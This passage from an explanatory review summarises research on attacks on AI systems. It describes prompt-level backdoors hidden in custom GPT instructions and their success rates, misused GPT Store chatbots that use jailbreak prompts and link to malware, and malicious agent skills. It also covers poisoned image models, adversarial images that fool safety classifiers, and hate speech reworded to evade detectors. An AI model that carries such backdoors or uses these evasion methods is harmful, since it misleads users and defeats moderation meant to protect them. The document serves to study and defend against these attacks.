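| Syntax | 0.851–0.995 | 0.065 | 0.381–0.944 |
| Semantic | 0.585–1.000 | 0.155 | 0.495–1.000 |

With two labels, random guessing would produce the attacker's label half the time, so the lowest semantic scores indicate almost no effect. Those scores come from the text messages, where the trigger was a message being legitimate, and the models weren't good at recognising legitimate messages.

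Zhang and colleagues say the backdoors leave normal performance almost intact, which is true of most of their tests but not those on text messages. With one semantic backdoor, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the text messages fell from 0.890 to 0.625, a drop that a company would probably notice if it tested the chatbot before using it.

Stronger models were generally easier to backdoor because they follow instructions better. This makes the problem hard to fix in the model itself, since a model that ignored unusual conditional rules would also ignore many legitimate ones, such as an instruction to answer billing questions differently from technical ones.

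Most of this evidence comes from tasks where the model chooses a label, but chatbots mostly write text, so Zhang and colleagues also tested word triggers on translation, summarising and maths problems. In these tests, the backdoor made the model refuse or give a preset answer, which was a number in the maths problems. It worked every time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku in translation and summarising, and 86.5% to 94.0% of the time in maths. It was far less reliable on the smaller models, except in translation. The researchers also added a backdoor to the published instructions of a real GPT for writing, but didn't release the result. This backdoor worked in 85% of attempts and hardly affected the quality of normal summaries.

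So the basic mechanism also works for written answers, at least in strong models. But a refusal or a preset number is easy to produce and for a user to spot. These tests don't show whether a backdoor could subtly slant advice over a long conversation.

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the word-level attack to programming and reports more harmful effects on newer models, including GPT-5.4. The attack had a success rate of 97.2% in making chatbots call vulnerable code safe, and 94.5% in making them insert a phishing link into comments on code. With the trigger but no backdoor, the unwanted output appeared in at most 7.5% of cases, so the hidden rule was responsible.

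Users can do little to protect themselves from these backdoors. Software that looks for out-of-place words detected 79 percent of the word triggers in one dataset but only 17 percent of the syntax triggers, and a semantic trigger adds no words for it to find. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to each input that instructed the model to ignore the backdoor. Against the word trigger on GPT-3.5, this lowered the attack success rate only from 0.998 to 0.985. The sentence referred to the backdoor by the heading the researchers had given it, which a real victim wouldn't know.

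The platform is better placed to detect backdoors because it can read the instructions. When GPT-4 judged the overall intent of 198 real GPT prompts with an added backdoor, it caught 84.8 percent but also flagged a quarter of the clean versions. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked the prompts sentence by sentence, both caught every backdoor, with false alarm rates of 5.8 and 7.7 percent respectively. Even at the lower rate, this check would wrongly flag about 174,000 of the roughly three million GPTs that then existed.

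False alarms may now be less of an obstacle. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 identified all three of the 2024 backdoor types and flagged no clean instructions. But they found that instructions another model had rewritten to look harmless usually got past such a check.

### Counting misused chatbots in the GPT Store

Nobody outside OpenAI can search the instructions of the store's GPTs for backdoors, but outsiders can look for GPTs that openly advertise a forbidden purpose. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *GPTRACKER*.

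The store's home page displayed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers' crawler searched the store for the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. It repeated this every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs.

A small version of GPT-4o then scored each GPT's risk from 0 to 1 for each of 11 forbidden scenarios, based on its name, description and suggested opening questions. To choose a cut-off, two researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand. They chose 0.70, which caught 83 percent of the misused GPTs in that sample, though 26 percent of the GPTs it flagged were harmless. Two researchers then checked all 3,166 GPTs above the cut-off and kept only the 2,051 that both considered misused, or about one in 370 GPTs.

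This count is a minimum, because a misused GPT with an innocent description wouldn't appear in it. The hand-labelled sample also contained no GPT that scored below 0.5, so the 83 percent doesn't cover misuse that the model rated as low risk.

The total also mixes different kinds of misuse, the largest groups being illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Judging by the most distinctive words in their descriptions, many in the fraud group disguise AI-written text, and many in the economic harm group give betting tips. One GPT that disguises AI-written text had 300,000 interactions, roughly two fifths of the total for all 2,051 GPTs.

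To see whether these GPTs did what they advertised, the researchers built a browser extension that sent each GPT its own opening questions. It held 4,579 conversations with 1,314 GPTs. GPTs that used no tools answered 77 percent of the questions about illegal activity, and those that called outside services answered all of them. The researchers present this as evidence that outside services help builders get around safeguards. But only 49 conversations, across all scenarios, used outside services alone, and GPTs that used them answered a smaller share of the questions about economic harm (64 percent) than GPTs without tools did (77 percent). One GPT without tools relied on a well-known jailbreak prompt, which the researchers extracted by prompt leaking.

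Earlier studies found that hostile prompts can also make GPTs reveal the files their builders upload. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigate whether there are other ways to get at these files.

*GPTRACKER* separately checked the websites that builders listed on their profiles, using VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies. It counted a site as malicious if at least four companies did. It found 50 malicious sites linked to 446 GPTs, most of which looked like legitimate services. One builder had made 80 GPTs, supposedly for tasks such as coding and logo design, that displayed a link to a suspected malware site. Users had interacted with these GPTs 139,435 times, although the data don't show how many users clicked the link.

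The researchers reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them were gone, the largest removal of misused GPTs in the data, and more disappeared in the following weeks. This is much better evidence that disclosure works than the group's jailbreak study provided, though it also shows that OpenAI's own review had missed many GPTs whose purpose was stated openly. Five builders made new versions of GPTs that OpenAI had taken down, and one of them just dropped the word "jailbroken" from the name.

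By 2026, researchers were finding similar problems with agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with program code, that give an AI agent new abilities. Malicious skills can be more dangerous than misused GPTs because their code can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the user's computer. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites one study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and a report of more than 800 in a single registry, about a fifth of the total. A few attackers may be responsible for many of the malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) attributes 54.1 percent of those in its data to a single actor who impersonated well-known brands. In the GPT Store, by contrast, 92 percent of the builders of misused GPTs had made only one.

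## Unsafe images, hateful memes and machine-written hate speech

Zhang's group has measured how often text-to-image models produce unsafe pictures, and how well safety classifiers, which label pictures or text as safe or unsafe, detect them. People often disagree about whether a picture is harmful, whereas the main check on a chatbot's reply to a forbidden question is whether it answered.

### How often image models produced unsafe pictures

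In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) first defined what counts as an "unsafe" image. They ran 4,047 risky prompts through Stable Diffusion with its filter switched off, used an existing detector to pick out suspicious images, and grouped these into 16 clusters by similarity. From the clusters they derived five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

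They then gave four sets of prompts to four models and generated three pictures per prompt. One set contained 500 toxic sentences from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for racist content. Another contained 404 prompts that Lexica returned for 66 unsafe keywords. For the third, they put 30 explicitly unsafe phrases into a fixed template. The last set contained 500 captions of everyday scenes and served as a harmless baseline. The models were Stable Diffusion, the closely related Latent Diffusion, and two open substitutes for OpenAI's DALL-E models.

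The researchers built their own classifier to label the 17,208 pictures. Three of them labelled 800 generated images by hand. They used some of these to train five small classifiers, one per category, on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On the remaining labelled images, the combined classifier was right 90 percent of the time and caught 78 percent of the unsafe pictures, while Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught 52 percent. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the new classifier labelled unsafe.

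| Prompts | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL-E 2 replica | DALL-E mini | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 18.13 | 22.00 | 7.67 | 15.53 | 15.83 |
| Lexica | 39.27 | 24.75 | 13.61 | 33.25 | 27.72 |
| Template | 68.89 | 30.00 | 26.67 | 76.67 | 50.56 |
| Harmless captions | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| All prompts | 18.92 | 15.53 | 7.16 | 16.64 | 14.56 |

The overall figure of 14.56 percent depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Harmless captions account for more than a third of the pictures, and without them the figure would be about 22 percent. The figure also doesn't show how often ordinary users get unsafe pictures, because the researchers chose the other three prompt sets to produce such pictures. Comparing models on the same prompts is more reliable, but their ranking changes with the prompt set. Stable Diffusion has the highest overall rate, but Latent Diffusion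 had a higher rate than it on the 4chan prompts, as did DALL-E mini on the templates.

Qu and colleagues trace the problem to training data. They estimate that 3.46 to 5.80 percent of it is unsafe, depending on the model. About three quarters of the unsafe images in Stable Diffusion's data were political, a broad category. For example, one of the Lexica prompts asks for a smiling Donald Trump holding green emeralds. The amount of unsafe training data did not predict which models were less safe. DALL-E mini had the smallest share of hateful training images but produced the most hateful pictures. How well a model follows prompts seems to matter too. The DALL-E 2 replica had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures, but its pictures also matched the harmful prompts least closely, so it may have been safer partly because it was less capable.

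### Aiming a known meme at a new target

Hateful memes often spread as variants, in which someone redraws a familiar image to attack a particular person or group. The second half of *Unsafe Diffusion* tests whether an image model can automate this. Given the names of 20 popular memes, DALL-E mini reproduced four and the other models none, so Qu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a full copy of Stable Diffusion and can retrain it.

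The researchers applied three existing image-editing methods to an antisemitic caricature and to the cartoon character Pepe the Frog. DreamBooth trains the whole model further on a few example pictures, so that it links them to a new word. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and only learns a numerical representation for the new word. SDEdit needs no training and reworks an existing picture according to a prompt. The researchers used 150 prompts based on real variants of the two memes and generated 2,400 pictures with each method.

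Automatic scores measured how closely each picture resembled the original meme and how well it matched the prompt. Pictures that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. For the main result, two of the researchers inspected 100 pictures per method. They counted a picture as a success if it kept the meme's typical features and clearly showed the intended target. DreamBooth succeeded 24 percent of the time, SDEdit 10 percent and Textual Inversion 9 percent.

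Even at 24 percent, an attacker would need to generate about four pictures to get a usable one. But the figure comes from only 100 pictures, and DreamBooth did much better with the caricature (30 percent) than with the frog (18 percent). The judges also did not have to decide whether viewers would see a picture as an attack on its target, which is far from obvious for the targets that were countries or companies, such as Facebook.

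### Safeguards on training data, prompts and outputs

*Unsafe Diffusion* proposes safeguards at three stages, starting with better filtering of the training data. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that filtering helps. They gave 1,334 risky prompts to three successive versions of Stable Diffusion and generated ten pictures per prompt. The average share of unsafe pictures fell from 0.209 in version 1.5 to 0.144 in version 2.1, whose developers had filtered adult content out of the training data. It fell again to 0.113 in the XL version of July 2023.

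The developers have not disclosed how they filtered XL's training data, so the second drop is harder to explain. Both drops are also weak evidence about violent or hateful images, because Wu and colleagues counted unsafe pictures with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which mostly detects sexual content, and most of their prompts were sexual.

Other problems got worse from version to version. When asked for pictures of people in ten occupations, version 1.5 showed only one gender for two of the occupations, and XL did so for eight. One detector of AI-generated images recognised 98.4 percent of version 1.5's pictures but only 36.7 percent of XL's. After further training on newer pictures, a second, more robust detector recognised at least 96.6 percent of the pictures from each of the three versions.

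The DreamBooth results show that cleaner training data does not stop someone who retrains the model afterwards. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), also from the group, examines a version of this threat in which ordinary users are the victims. The attacker poisons a model with doctored training examples so that a harmless prompt produces an unsafe image. The poisoning can also affect prompts the attacker did not choose, which might expose the attack, so the group also developed a stealthier variant. Checking prompts does not prevent this attack, because the user's prompt is harmless.

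A simple prompt filter did only moderately well, even against openly unsafe prompts. When Qu and colleagues blocked every prompt containing one of their 66 keywords, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 14.56 to 9.34 percent. They had used the same keywords to find the Lexica prompts, so the test favoured the filter. People who run an open model on their own computers can also leave such a filter out.

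They can also leave out the last safeguard, a classifier that checks finished pictures. Even when a company runs one, hateful memes may get through. The classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* flagged only 19 of the 43 successful memes (44.19 percent).

### How well classifiers recognise unsafe pictures

Most image classifiers learned from photographs and other real-world pictures, so they might do worse on generated ones. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 10,000 images, including real ones from the web and generated ones from Lexica. Three of the researchers labelled the images using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. The team then ran five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words.

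The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures a classifier catches with the share of its flagged pictures that are really unsafe. A perfect score is 1. The table compares GPT-4V, the vision-language model with the best overall score (0.709), with Q16, the conventional classifier that covers the most categories.

| Category | Q16, real | Q16, generated | GPT-4V, real | GPT-4V, generated |
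|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.613 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Sexual | not covered | not covered | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Political | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.605 | 0.909 |

Both classifiers did better on generated pictures in three of these categories, and GPT-4V's overall score hardly changed, so generated pictures are not harder to classify in general. Hate is the clear exception, although the drop may partly reflect the mix of images, since F1 falls when unsafe pictures are rarer even if the classifier is just as good. The two classifiers also failed in opposite ways. Q16 missed 30.6 percent of the hateful pictures, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4 percent but wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the safe ones. Both missed 58 hateful images, including neo-Nazi symbols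 in tattoos.

Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated pictures that classifiers got wrong were in an artistic style, and many combined several small images in a grid. To check whether these features caused the errors, they turned real photographs that classifiers had identified correctly into paintings or grids. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer, though only 17 originals and 153 altered versions remained after the researchers discarded those whose content had changed.

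Deliberate tampering reduced accuracy much more. The researchers used full access to each classifier to alter the images in ways too small for people to notice. The most effective method made the conventional classifiers get almost every image wrong. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, still got 71 percent of the real images and 59 percent of the generated ones right.

The group then trained LLaVA further on its own labelled images to create PerspectiveVision, an open classifier. It scored 0.844 on *UnsafeBench* test images, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. But on five datasets from other sources, the two scored almost the same, at 0.836 and 0.830. Much of PerspectiveVision's advantage on *UnsafeBench* may therefore come from learning how the group labels images. An open model that matches GPT-4V is still useful, since GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per thousand images.

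*Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) studies optical illusions in which an ordinary-looking scene also forms a hateful word or symbol. Of 1,860 pictures the researchers generated, 1,571 (84.5 percent) contained the hateful message, either obviously or subtly. Stronger settings made the message appear more often but also made it easier to see. The researchers used these pictures to test moderation classifiers and vision-language models, which have to detect the hidden shape as well as the scene.

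The rates in *Unsafe Diffusion* and the version study come from models released by mid-2023, so they can't be applied to the image generators of 2026. Newer research is moving to harms that a single picture may not reveal. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines hateful intent in picture stories that a user builds over several requests, where a filter that checks one panel at a time could pass every panel. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) studies the safety of newer generators that better understand what users ask for. Understanding also mattered for the DALL-E 2 replica, which was safer partly because it followed prompts badly.

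### Hate speech written by language models

*From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open vision-language models understand hateful memes, and whether malicious users could get the models to write new hateful content from them. The team collected 12,775 responses from seven models to 39 memes. Anyone generating hateful text this way at scale would still have to get it past the detectors that websites use.

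In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight such detectors on text from six language models. They asked each model to write about 34 identity groups, using both hostile and neutral prompts, with and without jailbreaks from the earlier study by Zhang's group. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts and judged 3,641 of them hateful. The table gives F1 scores for three detectors: the open model TweetHate, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective. The last column shows their scores on posts written by people.

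| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models. Their figures suggest that false alarms were a large part of the problem. Swearing appeared in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective wrongly flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. TweetHate's score barely changed, so detectors don't necessarily score lower on newer models. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

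Deliberately reworded hate speech poses a bigger problem. The researchers took 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged and used existing software to replace influential words until a detector no longer flagged the text. The best method had an attack success rate (ASR) between 0.966 and 0.975. Some texts stopped being hateful because the software had changed the name of the targeted group. When the researchers prevented it from changing those names, the ASR was still 0.852 to 0.955, and nearly all the texts they checked remained as hateful as before.

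This attack usually needs more than a hundred queries per text, and the attacker must see the detector's score each time. Public moderation services provide scores, but a website that only removes posts does not. An attacker can get around the query limit by training a copy of the detector and testing reworded texts on the copy. This method was 13 to 21 times faster, but only 21 to 50 percent of the texts got past the real detector.

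Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They got no hate speech from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or the open model GPT-OSS, but a small model from the French company Mistral produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. The team used the same two old jailbreak prompts as the original study, so these results don't show that OpenAI's models would resist new ones.

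The replication confirmed that rewording defeats detectors, but found the original rates slightly too high. Shen and colleagues had used one cut-off score to select texts for the OpenAI detector and another to judge the attacks, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as harmless before they were changed. On a fresh sample, the attack success rate was 0.062 lower on average. With OpenAI's newer moderation model, it fell by roughly another 0.05, but even the weakest rewording method still succeeded in about 70 percent of attempts.

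### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

All these scores measure how well a classifier matches the researchers' labels. Agreement between the three people labelling images in *Unsafe Diffusion* had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, and in *UnsafeBench* it was 0.47. The group's jailbreak study reached 0.925, so deciding whether a picture is unsafe is much harder than recognising a jailbreak prompt. Because people often disagree about the image labels, small differences in score between image classifiers mean little.

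The papers deal with this by using a written definition and a majority vote. *HateBench* uses the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people and discriminatory language about them because of who they are. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.846 overall, ranging from 0.961 for GPT-4's texts to 0.610 for texts from OPT, an older Meta model. The researchers did the labelling themselves to avoid exposing others to the material, and because recognising hate symbols takes expertise. However, three colleagues may share assumptions that a larger and more varied group would question.

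Some images are hard to label even with a definition. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that whether nudity or violence is still unsafe in a work of art is an open question. They labeled such images by content and intention, regardless of style. Someone who disagrees with that choice would count some of the classifiers' supposed errors on paintings as correct answers.

Even with fixed labels, the cut-off score can determine which texts get flagged. Becker and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each detector its best overall F1. At its cut-off, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that called gay people awesome. The problem disappeared when they used the original study's results, so they attribute it to their own cut-offs.
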